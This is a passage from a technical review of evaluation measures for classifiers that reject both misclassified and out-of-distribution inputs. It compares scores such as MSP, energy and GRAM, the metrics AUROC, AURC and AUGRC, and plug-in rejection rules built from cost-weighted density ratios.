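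MSP had a median AUROC(M,O) of about 50%, the same as guessing, however accurate the classifier was. Only GRAM, ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis score had medians of at least 60%, and no other detector's median exceeded 55%. GRAM compares feature statistics at several depths in the network with their range for each class in the training data.

As accuracy falls, misclassified inputs get more weight in the pooled in-distribution AUROC and pull it down, even if the score ranks each group as well as before. This explains much of the correlation that earlier studies found between accuracy and OOD detection.

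On the clothing photographs, real mistakes in 38% of the labels lowered MSP's pooled AUROC from 77.6% to 66.0%, but lowered GRAM's only from 91.0% to 89.1%. These figures are for the best classifier for each set of labels. GRAM's best results came from ResNet-18, and it often scored below 50% on the other two types of network.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider the poor separation an overlooked limitation and recommend scores based on distances between features. But they end by asking whether anyone really wants to exclude misclassified inputs from detection. A rejection rule should not exclude them. MSP's fall from 77.6% may come partly from giving low scores to misclassified inputs as their number grows, which is what a rejection rule needs.

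Krumpl and colleagues found better separation on ImageNet. They compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in how they were trained. The eight OOD sets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial images. These are the AUROCs for three of the detectors, summarised across classifiers and kinds of OOD data:

| Score | Correct against misclassified | Correct against OOD | Misclassified against OOD |
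|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

On the ResNet-50 with its original training, all 21 detectors separated errors from OOD inputs better than chance. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that OOD detectors do more than find errors. The two studies' results are compatible, since one used small images and mostly noisy labels, and the other used larger images and standard labels. In both, feature-based scores separated the two groups much better than MSP. Even at 67.7%, MSP puts almost a third of the pairs in the wrong order, so it would sort a queue of rejected inputs poorly.

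The figures also depend on which score is paired with which classifier. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in pooled AUROC to the kind of OOD data, 21% to the interaction between classifier and detector, 10% to the classifier alone and 7% to the detector alone. Training with CutMix or with MixUp, which blends whole images and their labels, almost removed the gap between AUROC(C,O) and AUROC(M,O) for every detector. A newer training recipe that included both methods raised accuracy from 76% to 81%, but it also raised the false positive rate of the largest logit from 31% to 78% when the OOD inputs were wild species from iNaturalist. An AUROC(M,O) measured on one classifier may therefore not hold for another.

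### A better pooled figure from a worse rejection score

The table shows a real case of the reversal that the pooling identities allow. KNN has the higher pooled in-distribution AUROC, even though MSP beats it in both comparisons that matter for SCOD, by 21.6 points at separating correct from misclassified inputs and by 1.6 points at separating correct from OOD inputs.

KNN's pooled figure is 87.93%, which lies between its 89.13% for correct inputs and its 83.96% for misclassified ones. Its position implies an accuracy of about 77%. The same weights give MSP a pooled figure of about 85.4%:

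$$0.768\times 90.72+0.232\times 67.70\approx 85.4.$$

The average accuracy of the 56 classifiers was slightly lower, at 74.6%, and would give 84.9%. KNN's 16-point lead in ranking errors above OOD inputs adds 3.8 points to its pooled figure, more than offsetting the 1.2 points it loses on correct inputs. GRAM gains even more this way. Its pooled figure must be about 89.7%, although it cannot distinguish errors from correct predictions at all.

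Pooled-reject AUROC reverses the order. With equal numbers of errors and OOD inputs, it is 87.7% for MSP, 76.1% for KNN and 69.9% for GRAM, and MSP also leads at every other proportion. MSP's lead on OOD inputs is small, though, and may not hold for a particular classifier, because these figures summarize results for 56 classifiers.

### Should a detector ignore correctness?

Krumpl and colleagues count GRAM's nearly equal figures for correct and misclassified inputs as a strength. This is reasonable when the goal is to detect new classes, because whether a picture shows a leopard doesn't depend on whether the classifier can tell lions from tigers.

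A score can separate both correctly classified and misclassified inputs from OOD inputs while still reflecting correctness. If it ranks correct inputs first, errors second and OOD inputs last, it separates each pair of groups perfectly. Even the best possible novelty detector would probably give errors somewhat lower scores than correct inputs. A badly written 5 looks more like a symbol from another alphabet than a neat 5 does, and a classifier is also more likely to misread it. To reach 50% for correct against misclassified inputs, a detector might have to discard that evidence of novelty.

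GRAM's 50% is therefore not a target, but it suggests that GRAM uses different information from MSP, so the two could be useful together in a rule with two thresholds.

### Uncertainty about the label and membership of the distribution

The ImageNet photographs with several defensible labels showed that scores such as MSP can fail to separate doubt about which listed label applies from doubt about whether any does. Li and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which a classifier is confident about a novel input. This always harms a rejection rule, because the rule accepts an answer that cannot be right. ImageNet classifiers were about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar images. Across 14 classifiers and several OOD sets, rules using logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of novel images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

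They found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but its false positive rate was above 95% on the SNLI dataset and above 92% on QNLI. The SNLI result is weak evidence for a rejection rule, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data and many of the confident answers may have been right. QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers, is a better example of a new task.

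Distances between features have a different weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the novel class. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. With ImageNet classifiers, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the score's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the novel images, and directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

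Modelling the familiar data directly can also rank inputs in the wrong order, even when the model is perfect. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives its highest score at 0 and lower scores on both sides. It therefore scores a novel 1 higher than a familiar −2, although novel inputs tend to be larger, and its AUROC is about 85.5%. A wrong model that puts the familiar mean far below zero ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and reaches 92.1%, the best possible here. The best ranking depends on the ratio of the two densities, $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, so it depends on what the novel inputs are like.

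Training on an extra class for "anything else" adds that information, but only for the kinds of novelty the class includes. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then detected bottles and cans as novel, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Someone building a detector for new classes therefore has to decide which kinds of novelty it should catch and test it on those.

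## What do the separate figures say about the risk of a deployed classifier?

The two false positive rates (FPRs) give the shares of misclassified and OOD inputs that a rejection rule accepts. Someone who relies on the accepted answers needs to know what share of those answers are wrong. This risk depends on the FPRs, the classifier's accuracy and the share of inputs that are OOD, so a lower FPR doesn't always mean a lower risk.

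### Why the pairwise figures don't compare classifiers

Take two classifiers, each with a rule that accepts 95% of its correct predictions, and test each on 1,000 in-distribution inputs.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 855 of 900 | 665 of 700 |
| Errors accepted | 60 of 100 | 120 of 300 |
| FPR for errors | 60% | 40% |
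| Errors among accepted predictions | 6.6% | 15.3% |

The second classifier has a lower FPR than the first, but its accepted predictions are wrong more than twice as often because it makes three times as many errors before any inputs are rejected. It also accepts fewer inputs, 785 compared with 915.

AUROC has the same problem because each classifier makes its own errors. Kim and colleagues credited this objection to a 2020 paper by Ashukha and colleagues, then extended it to the joint task.

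AUROC can rise because a classifier gets worse. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* warns that a method which lowers accuracy may add errors that are easy to detect. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, its AUROC for correct against misclassified inputs is 85%, and 100 of the correct inputs have the lowest scores of all. Suppose its labels for those 100 inputs then become wrong while every score stays the same. The remaining 800 correct inputs score above every new error, and they score above the old errors in 95.6% of pairs, so the AUROC rises to 97.8%. Yet no threshold gives fewer wrong answers than before. The AUROC for correct against OOD inputs would normally rise too, because the lowest-scoring inputs are no longer in the correct group.

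The pairwise figures are therefore suited to comparing scores on one trained classifier. Comparing classifiers requires a measure that also counts each classifier's errors.

### Selective risk

Xia and Bouganis define such a measure for a mixed stream of inputs. A share $\alpha$ of the inputs is in-distribution and the rest are OOD. Accepting a correct prediction costs nothing, accepting a misclassified input costs $\beta$, and accepting an OOD input costs $1-\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A single parameter is enough because only the relative cost matters. Selective risk is the average cost of the accepted predictions. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ and a rule with recall $r$, it is

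$$R=\frac{\beta\,\alpha(1-a)f_M+(1-\beta)(1-\alpha)f_O}{\alpha\,a\,r+\alpha(1-a)f_M+(1-\alpha)f_O},$$

where $f_M$ and $f_O$ are the FPRs for misclassified and OOD inputs at the threshold in use.

With equal costs, $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $R$ is half the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Below, "error rate" means that share, which is easier to read than $R$. Every accepted OOD input counts as wrong.

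An engineer can choose $\beta$ to match the harm each kind of mistake would do, but cannot choose $\alpha$. Xia and Bouganis note that Kim and colleagues tested only one setting, with equal costs and an unstated in-distribution share.

### Averaging the risk over thresholds

Selective risk is measured at one threshold, and the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages it over all thresholds. The ten inputs from the earlier example illustrate this. The rule accepts one more input in each row, and every mistake counts as a loss of 1.

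| Inputs accepted | Latest input | Wrong answers so far | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Misclassified | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Correct | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 6 | OOD | 2 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 7 | Correct | 2 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 8 | Misclassified | 3 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 9 | OOD | 4 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
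| 10 | OOD | 5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The average of the selective risks is 0.239, which papers that multiply AURC by 1,000 would print as 239. (The last column belongs to a newer measure, described below.)

Xia and Bouganis prefer to average risk over recall, which gives the area under the risk–recall curve (AURR). Here that is the average over the five rows that add a correct input, 0.097. They also report the risk at 95% recall, which is 0.29 here because reaching that recall requires accepting all five correct inputs. In their experiments, differences between scores were easier to see with AURR than with AURC.

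Neither recall-based measure is enough by itself to compare classifiers. Xia and Bouganis give the extreme case of a classifier that classifies only one input correctly. If that input has the highest score, the AURR is perfect, although the classifier is useless. AURC avoids this problem because at high coverage the rule has to accept the wrong answers too. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends AURC as the main measure because it combines accuracy with the quality of the ranking.

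An AURC that includes OOD inputs is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were. On all the test images in the small-image benchmark of Kim and colleagues, MSP had an AURC of 773, against 75 for errors alone. Most of the 773 is unavoidable because the classifier labels only about 9% of these images correctly, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 697.

Papers also define coverage differently. Kim and colleagues use the share of all inputs that are accepted. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues use the share of in-distribution inputs that are accepted, but still count accepted OOD inputs as mistakes. Under Li's definition, the average for the ten inputs is taken over the seven rows that add an in-distribution input, and is 0.159.

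Under the second definition, AURC depends on how a score orders the inputs that should be rejected, because full coverage requires accepting every misclassified input and any OOD inputs that score higher. Suppose a score ranks the five correct inputs first, then the two misclassified ones, then the three OOD ones. Its AURC is 0.065. If the OOD inputs come before the misclassified ones, the AURC is 0.135, although a threshold just below the correct inputs gives a perfect rejection rule in both cases. When coverage includes all inputs, the AURC is 0.177 for both orders. Counting only in-distribution inputs in coverage thus partly reintroduces the fault of pooled in-distribution AUROC, which rewards a score for ranking errors above novel inputs.

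That matters for the comparison of MSP and energy by Li and colleagues:

| In-distribution data and network | OOD inputs | AURC, MSP | AURC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Near | 203 | 206 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Far | 368 | 346 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | Near | 241 | 356 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | Far | 98 | 214 |

Energy tends to rank errors above OOD inputs more than MSP does, so this definition should favour it. It still does worse than MSP in three of the four comparisons, and by a wide margin on ImageNet. The definition may partly explain its one win, on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. AURC also rises with the number of OOD images in the test, so the higher figures for far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100 do not show that those inputs were harder to reject than the near-OOD ones. Li and colleagues also extend AURC to rules with two scores.

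### The trouble with AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. Three of the four researchers who had recommended AURC in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* co-wrote the later paper.

The weight comes from dividing by the number of accepted inputs. If the top-ranked prediction is wrong, that error adds 1 to the selective risk when the rule accepts one input, ½ when it accepts two, ⅓ when it accepts three, and so on. An error further down the ranking adds nothing until the rule accepts that input, and by then the fractions are smaller. In a test with 10,000 inputs, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle.

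When two of ten predictions are wrong, one confidence score might rank the errors first and last, while another ranks them fifth and sixth. Both scores have an AUROC of 50%, but the first has an AURC of 0.303 and the second 0.149. Traub and colleagues construct a similar case with 20 predictions in which the system with the better AURC has both lower accuracy and a lower AUROC.

They also found this on real data. On CIFAR-10, they compared a score from Deep Gamblers, which trains a classifier with an option to abstain, with the entropy of repeated predictions made with parts of the network switched off. The Deep Gamblers system had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better, but its AURC was worse. Four confident errors out of 446 caused the peaks in its selective risk up to a coverage of about 27%. Both systems' confident errors were on images with ambiguous or wrong labels, so AURC may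 exaggerate the effect of mistakes in the test labels.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by the total number of inputs instead. The result, called generalized risk, estimates the probability that the prediction for an incoming input is both wrong and accepted. The area under its curve is called AUGRC. Joining the values in the last column of the table with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.155.

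AUGRC also follows from two familiar quantities. If $p$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and $A$ is the AUROC for right against wrong answers, then

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-A)\,p\,(1-p)+\tfrac12(1-p)^2 .$$

The first term falls as the ranking improves, and the second remains even when the ranking is perfect. Twice the AUGRC is the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, either both are misclassified or only one is and it has the higher score. A random score has an AUGRC of $\tfrac12(1-p)$. In the earlier example, where the classifier gets 100 fewer labels right, AUGRC worsens from 0.0185 to 0.0235 while AUROC rises from 85% to 97.8%.

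The same formula covers the joint task if OOD inputs count as wrong, with pooled-reject AUROC in place of $A$. Splitting that AUROC into its two parts gives

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=p_C\big[p_M(1-A_{CM})+p_O(1-A_{CO})\big]+\tfrac12(p_M+p_O)^2,$$

where $p_C$, $p_M$ and $p_O$ are the shares of correct, misclassified and OOD inputs, and $A_{CM}$ and $A_{CO}$ are the two pairwise AUROCs. For the ten inputs, this is 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1/15) + 0.125 = 0.155. So a reader who knows the accuracy and the pairwise AUROCs can compute AUGRC for any share of OOD inputs. AURC has no such formula, since it depends on where in the ranking each error lies.

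Traub and colleagues reran the comparison from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of the 13 scores in the ranking on five of the six datasets. The rankings were mostly stable when they resampled the test data 500 times, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

Many papers subtract the lowest possible AURC to remove the effect of accuracy. Traub and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this excess AURC still depends on accuracy, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between classifiers. Subtracting the lowest possible AUGRC leaves only the first term of the formula, the ranking error scaled by $p(1-p)$.

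AURC's heavy weight on confident errors is appropriate when a system will answer only the tenth of its inputs it is most sure about, because an error at the highest confidence then does more harm than one in the middle of the ranking. AUGRC seems the better default when nobody has chosen a threshold yet, or when some test labels may be wrong. Traub and colleagues still consider selective risk appropriate for a system with a known threshold, because a patient can learn from it how often an accepted prediction is wrong.

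### From false positive rates to an error rate

The FPRs given earlier for MSP and energy on the ResNet-50 of Xia and Bouganis are enough to calculate error rates. The classifier gets 19.01% of in-distribution images wrong, so on 10,000 of them it would make 8,099 correct predictions and 1,901 errors. At 95% recall, both rules accept 7,694 of the correct predictions. The table adds different numbers of OOD images and uses each score's average FPR over the nine OOD sets.

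| OOD images added | Errors accepted (MSP / energy) | OOD images accepted (MSP / energy) | Error rate, MSP | Error rate, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 991 / 1,327 | 0 / 0 | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| 1,000 | 991 / 1,327 | 433 / 353 | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| 4,200 | 991 / 1,327 | 1,817 / 1,483 | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| 10,000 | 991 / 1,327 | 4,325 / 3,532 | 40.9% | 38.7% |

With 1,000 OOD images, the error rate without rejection would be 26.4%, so both rules reduce it, and MSP reduces it more. Energy accepts 336 more misclassified in-distribution images than MSP, however many OOD images there are. But it accepts about 79 fewer of every 1,000 OOD images, so it matches MSP at about 4,200 OOD images, or about 30% of the total.

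The change comes much later under pooled-reject AUROC, near 15,000 OOD images, or 60% of the total. It comes at the same point under AUGRC, which ranks scores in the same order as pooled-reject AUROC when the classifier and the mixture are fixed. The two points differ from the first number because energy's lead on OOD images, relative to its deficit on errors, is larger at 95% recall than on average over all thresholds. An engineer who will run the rule at 95% recall should use the first number.

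These figures are calculated from averages over OOD sets and training runs, not measured on one mixed stream. The comparison depends at least as much on the kind of OOD input as on the number, and the averages obscure this. Energy would overtake MSP at about 1,200 OOD images if they were all random noise, about 1,300 if they were colorectal tissue, and about 22,000 if they were the wild species of iNaturalist. On three of the nine sets, including the related ImageNet classes, energy accepts more OOD images than MSP does, so it never overtakes MSP.

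### Varying the share and the cost

Xia and Bouganis also measured the risk directly on mixtures. They pooled the OOD sets and drew different amounts from the pool to vary $\alpha$ with $\beta$ fixed at 0.5, then varied $\beta$ with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. They did this for all the OOD data together, for a "close" group with the related ImageNet classes and three sets of ordinary photographs, and for a "far" group with textures, noise and the two medical sets.

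MSP was best when $\alpha$ or $\beta$ was high, so that errors on familiar inputs dominated the risk. As either fell, the other scores improved relative to MSP, and some overtook it. But energy was worse than MSP over most of the range, and over all of it on the close group. Energy was clearly better only on the far group when OOD inputs were common.

The averages agree with these results group by group. Over the four close sets, energy accepts 46.3% of OOD images and MSP 44.8%, so energy should do worse at any share of OOD images. Over the four far sets, energy accepts 17.7% and MSP 37.6%, so energy should do better once there are about 1,700 OOD images for every 10,000 familiar ones. The two approaches differ more on all the OOD data together, where the table above has energy slightly ahead at equal numbers. This may be because the table gives every OOD set the same weight, while drawing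 from a pool gives more weight to larger sets, and because Xia and Bouganis also report the AURR, which covers all thresholds and not only the one at 95% recall. Their result is the better guide to how the scores behave on a real mixture, though their mixture also depends on which sets they collected.

The point where the ranking changes depends on the relative harm of accepting an OOD image and accepting an error. If accepting an OOD image does four times as much harm ($\beta=0.2$), energy has the lower selective risk from about 830 OOD images, compared with 4,200 when the harms are equal. If accepting an error does four times as much harm ($\beta=0.8$), MSP has the lower selective risk at every share of OOD images.

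That last result is partly an artefact of dividing by the number of accepted inputs. MSP accepts more OOD images, and because each has a low weight under $\beta=0.8$, they reduce its average harm. Both rules accept the same number of correct predictions, so a user might instead compare the total harm from the wrong ones. By that measure, energy does less harm than MSP from about 17,000 OOD images if an accepted misclassification is four times as harmful as an accepted OOD image, and from about 1,060 if the reverse is true. The two comparisons always agree when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and the rules have equal recall. When the harms differ, the total harm per incoming input, which is generalized risk weighted by harm, is easier to defend.

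### When nobody knows the share of OOD inputs

A rough range for the share of inputs that are OOD can be enough to choose between two scores on the same classifier. At a fixed recall, the number of wrong answers that a rule accepts grows linearly with the number of OOD inputs, so a score that is better at both ends of the range is better everywhere in between. An engineer who is confident that less than a quarter of inputs will be OOD could choose MSP from the averages above, provided the OOD inputs resemble the mix of sets behind those averages.

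This reasoning assumes that the FPRs stay the same when the OOD share changes. That holds for MSP or energy on a fixed classifier, because the score of one image doesn't depend on the others. It can fail for test-time adaptation, in which a classifier keeps adjusting to batches of unlabelled inputs after deployment. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tested such methods with 25%, 50% and 75% of each batch OOD, where earlier benchmarks had used only 50%. Performance was highly sensitive to the share, and the paper describes robustness to it as an open challenge. For these methods, an evaluator has to measure the FPRs again at each share, because reweighting the old ones may give a wrong result.

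### Which group causes the errors

A risk curve for one mixture gives the error rate at each threshold, but not how many of the errors are misclassified familiar images and how many are OOD images. At 4,200 OOD images, MSP and energy have nearly the same error rate, but misclassified familiar images make up about 35% of MSP's wrong answers and 47% of energy's.

The best fix depends on where the errors come from. Suppose the engineer using MSP can either raise the classifier's accuracy to 90% or halve the share of OOD images that the rule accepts, and that the other rates stay the same (a new classifier would not guarantee this). With 1,000 OOD images, raising accuracy lowers the error rate from 15.6% to 10.0%, while halving OOD acceptance lowers it to 13.6%. With 10,000, halving OOD acceptance helps more, lowering the error rate from 40.9% to 29.1%, compared with 36.2% for raising accuracy.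 The engineer can work this out from the separate FPRs and the accuracy, but not from the original error rate alone.

On small images, outlier exposure lowered Kim and colleagues' combined AURC from 773 to 740. The separate figures improved only for far-OOD images, and error detection got worse. The combined figure still improved because far-OOD images made up 70% of the test. A hospital with few novel cases would therefore learn little from it about its own risk.

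A similar problem appears with text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) measured selective risk on a mix of familiar and near-OOD texts and found that rejecting by energy hardly reduced it. In the same paper, rejecting by another score, DICE, removed only 34% of the OOD texts on one pair of datasets at 80% coverage, compared with about 20% if texts were rejected at random. A risk curve alone would not show that so few OOD texts were removed.

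Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, report a more extreme case. Their systems first accept an input as one of the known classes or reject it as unknown, and a second score then estimates how likely that decision is to be wrong. The decision is wrong if it accepts an unknown input, rejects a known one, or assigns a known input to the wrong class. The score adds up the estimated risks of these errors, plus a penalty for poorly supported rejections, using weights that Erlygin and colleagues tuned on validation data.

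On questions from Yahoo Answers, tuning raised the AUROC for detecting any wrong decision from 0.59 to 0.79. Nearly all the mistakes were false rejections, and the AUROC for those rose from 0.53 to 0.90. For false acceptances it fell from 0.77 to 0.20, so the tuned score usually rated wrongly accepted unknown questions among the safer decisions. Erlygin and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to the harm each kind of error would do in a given deployment, and the need for that is visible only in the separate figures.

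## Can one score reject both groups, or are two needed?

One score is enough if it combines the chance that the classifier mislabels an in-distribution input with how much more common such inputs are among OOD inputs than among in-distribution ones. In-distribution data can provide an estimate of the first quantity, but a reliable estimate of the second requires data or an assumption about the OOD inputs. When the second estimate is poor, a cautious way of combining the two often works better than the formula that is best in theory.

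### The best rule for given costs

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the inputs in deployment are OOD. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the classifier is wrong about an in-distribution input $x$. For a perfectly trained network, this is one minus the MSP. Let $g(x)=p_O(x)/p_I(x)$ be the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density. If $g(x)=3$, inputs like $x$ are three times as common among OOD inputs as among in-distribution inputs.

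Accepting an error costs $c_M$, accepting an OOD input costs $c_O$ and rejecting an in-distribution input costs $c_R$. Among inputs that look like $x$, the familiar ones occur in proportion to $(1-\pi)p_I(x)$ and the novel ones in proportion to $\pi p_O(x)$. The expected cost of accepting is therefore $(1-\pi)p_I(x)\,r(x)\,c_M+\pi p_O(x)\,c_O$, and the expected cost of rejecting is $(1-\pi)p_I(x)\,c_R$. The rule should reject when accepting costs more. Dividing both costs by $(1-\pi)p_I(x)$ gives the condition for rejection:

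$$c_M\,r(x)+c_O\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)>c_R .$$

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) derive a rule of this form in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The costs in their rule already include the share of OOD inputs.

Suppose both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1, rejecting a familiar input has a loss of 0.2, and one input in ten is novel. The rule then rejects when $r+g/9$ is above 0.2. The table shows the results for the four pictures from the lion-or-tiger example, using the MSPs given earlier and made-up density ratios.

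| Picture | $r$ | $g$ | $r+g/9$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lion | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.03 | Accept |
| Blurred tiger | 0.38 | 0.1 | 0.39 | Reject |
| Leopard | 0.29 | 3 | 0.62 | Reject |
| Car | 0.07 | 20 | 2.29 | Reject |

A rule that used only $r$, with the same limit of 0.2, would accept the car, and one that used only $g$ would accept the blurred tiger. MSP alone could exclude the car if the threshold were raised above 0.93, but that would also reject familiar pictures with an MSP of 0.85, which are worth accepting at these costs.

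On a graph with $r$ on the horizontal axis and $g$ on the vertical axis, the boundary between accepting and rejecting is a straight line that meets the axes at $r=0.2$ and $g=1.8$. A threshold on MSP alone gives a vertical line, and a pure novelty detector gives a horizontal one. These are special cases of the general rule, which reduces to a fixed MSP threshold (a rule Chow published in 1970) if accepting OOD inputs carries no penalty, and to a threshold on the density ratio if errors carry no penalty. The general rule amounts to an MSP threshold that varies with the input, here $0.8+g/9$.

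The ratio $g$ compares OOD inputs with all in-distribution inputs, including misclassified ones. Ranking inputs by $g$ gives the highest possible pooled in-distribution AUROC. This AUROC is therefore suitable for judging $g$, but it is a poor measure of the full rejection rule.

### Does one ranking serve every threshold?

With the costs above, changing $c_R$ moves the line without tilting it, so a single ranking by $r+g/9$ is best at every threshold. Other definitions of the task tilt the line. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, minimise a weighted sum of the error rate among accepted in-distribution inputs and the FPR for OOD inputs, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The rule must accept at least a share $\rho$ of all in-distribution inputs. They prove that the best score is

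$$s(x)=r(x)+\frac{\alpha\rho}{1-\alpha}\,g(x),$$

with high values rejected. At $\alpha=0.5$, the weight on $g$ is 0.95 when the rule must accept 95% of familiar inputs and 0.5 when it must accept half. The weight changes because the error rate divides by the number of accepted familiar inputs, while the FPR does not.

Narasimhan and colleagues instead limit the share of all inputs that the rule may reject. This suits a hospital whose doctors can review a fixed number of cases, but the best weight then depends on the share of inputs that are novel. Franc and colleagues prefer to limit only the share of in-distribution inputs rejected, because the share of novel inputs is usually unknown and changes over time.

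If only the rejection of correct predictions does any harm, $c_R$ becomes $c_R(1-r)$, and the boundary is still a line. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) takes a related approach, using one pair of densities, for correct and for wrong predictions, without asking whether a wrong prediction comes from a familiar or a novel input. In the notation used here, the ratio of wrong to correct predictions is proportional to

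$$\frac{r(x)+\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}g(x)}{1-r(x)} .$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test between two distributions, ranking inputs by this ratio gives the highest possible pooled-reject AUROC for that mixture. Each mixture therefore has a single best score, but that score may change with the share of novel inputs.

### What in-distribution data cannot teach

Labelled in-distribution data show where the classifier goes wrong, so they contain information about $r$, but they contain none about $p_O$. Franc and colleagues formalize this by proving that SCOD is not PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable from in-distribution data alone, unless the algorithm has only one rejection rule to choose from. A task is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best rule with probability arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the underlying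 distributions.

Suppose, for example, that two zoos train a classifier on the same pictures of lions and tigers, a few of them taken at night. At the first zoo, the novel inputs are night photographs of foxes. At the second, they are daytime photographs of cars. The best rule for the first zoo rejects night photographs much more readily than the best rule for the second. But an algorithm given only the shared training pictures has no basis for choosing between the two rules, and more pictures of lions and tigers will not help.

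The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every kind of novelty, but it does not imply that every detector fails. Franc and colleagues therefore call it futile to look for an efficient method that uses only in-distribution data and assumes nothing about the distributions. Existing scores rest on such assumptions, which are often unstated. Residual, for example, relies on the assumption that novel inputs have unusual features, which held for the texture pictures of Xia and Bouganis but not for the colonoscopy video.

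### Plug-in estimators and unlabelled data

A plug-in estimator replaces $r$ and $g$ in the optimal rule with estimates. For $r$, both groups of researchers use one minus the MSP. For $g$, Narasimhan and colleagues offer two methods. Their black-box method treats any existing OOD score as $1/g$. They prove that the resulting rule's loss exceeds the best rule's by at most four times the combined average error of the two estimates. This bound is useful only if the OOD score approximates a density ratio, which neither the feature norm nor Residual was designed to do.

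The second method learns $g$ from unlabelled inputs recorded while a system is in use, which are a mixture of familiar and novel ones. One trains a second classifier to tell this mixture from a sample of known in-distribution inputs. If a share $\rho_U$ of the mixture is novel, the ratio $q(x)$ of the mixture's density to the in-distribution density is $1-\rho_U+\rho_U\,g(x)$. Solving for $g$ gives

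$$g(x)=\frac{q(x)-(1-\rho_U)}{\rho_U}.$$

For example, if half of the mixture is novel and $q(x)=3$, then $g(x)=5$. The correction leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, so it does not change the AUROC of $g$ as an OOD detector. It matters when we add $g$ to $r$, because the sum depends on the size of $g$.

The share $\rho_U$ is unknown too. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate it from inputs that are certainly familiar, for which $g=0$ and therefore $q=1-\rho_U$. Franc and colleagues include it in the second classifier, in a method called POSCOD. Suppose the two samples are equally large and half of the mixture is novel. Even the most typical lion then comes from the known sample with a probability of only 2/3, because the mixture contains one such picture for every two in the known sample. Ordinary logistic regression allows this probability to approach 1. POSCOD learns the upper limit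 from the data and works out $\rho_U$ from it:

$$P(\text{known}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+|a|+\exp(\theta^\top[\phi(x);1])}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ are the network's features, and the learned number $a$ sets the limit at $1/(1+|a|)$. The formula is exact if the features of both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. POSCOD also requires that the OOD distribution not contain a portion of the in-distribution one, since otherwise no data could determine $\rho_U$.

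Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using mixtures in which half the inputs were novel. The table gives their weighted risk with $\alpha=0.5$, averaged over all levels of in-distribution acceptance. Lower values are better.

| OOD set | MSP | Learned $g$ alone | $r$ plus weighted $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 17.5% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| NINCO (near) | 13.6% | 16.7% | 7.4% |
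| iNaturalist | 9.4% | 12.7% | 4.2% |
| Textures | 12.2% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 11.1% | 15.7% | 6.5% |

The sum performs far better than either part alone, as the theory predicts, and it helps even on the near-OOD sets where most detectors do poorly. The correction for familiar inputs in the mixture accounts for about one percentage point on each set. But POSCOD learned $g$ from up to half of the images in the same OOD set that supplied the test images, so these results apply to a system whose recorded inputs already contain the kind of OOD inputs it will later receive.

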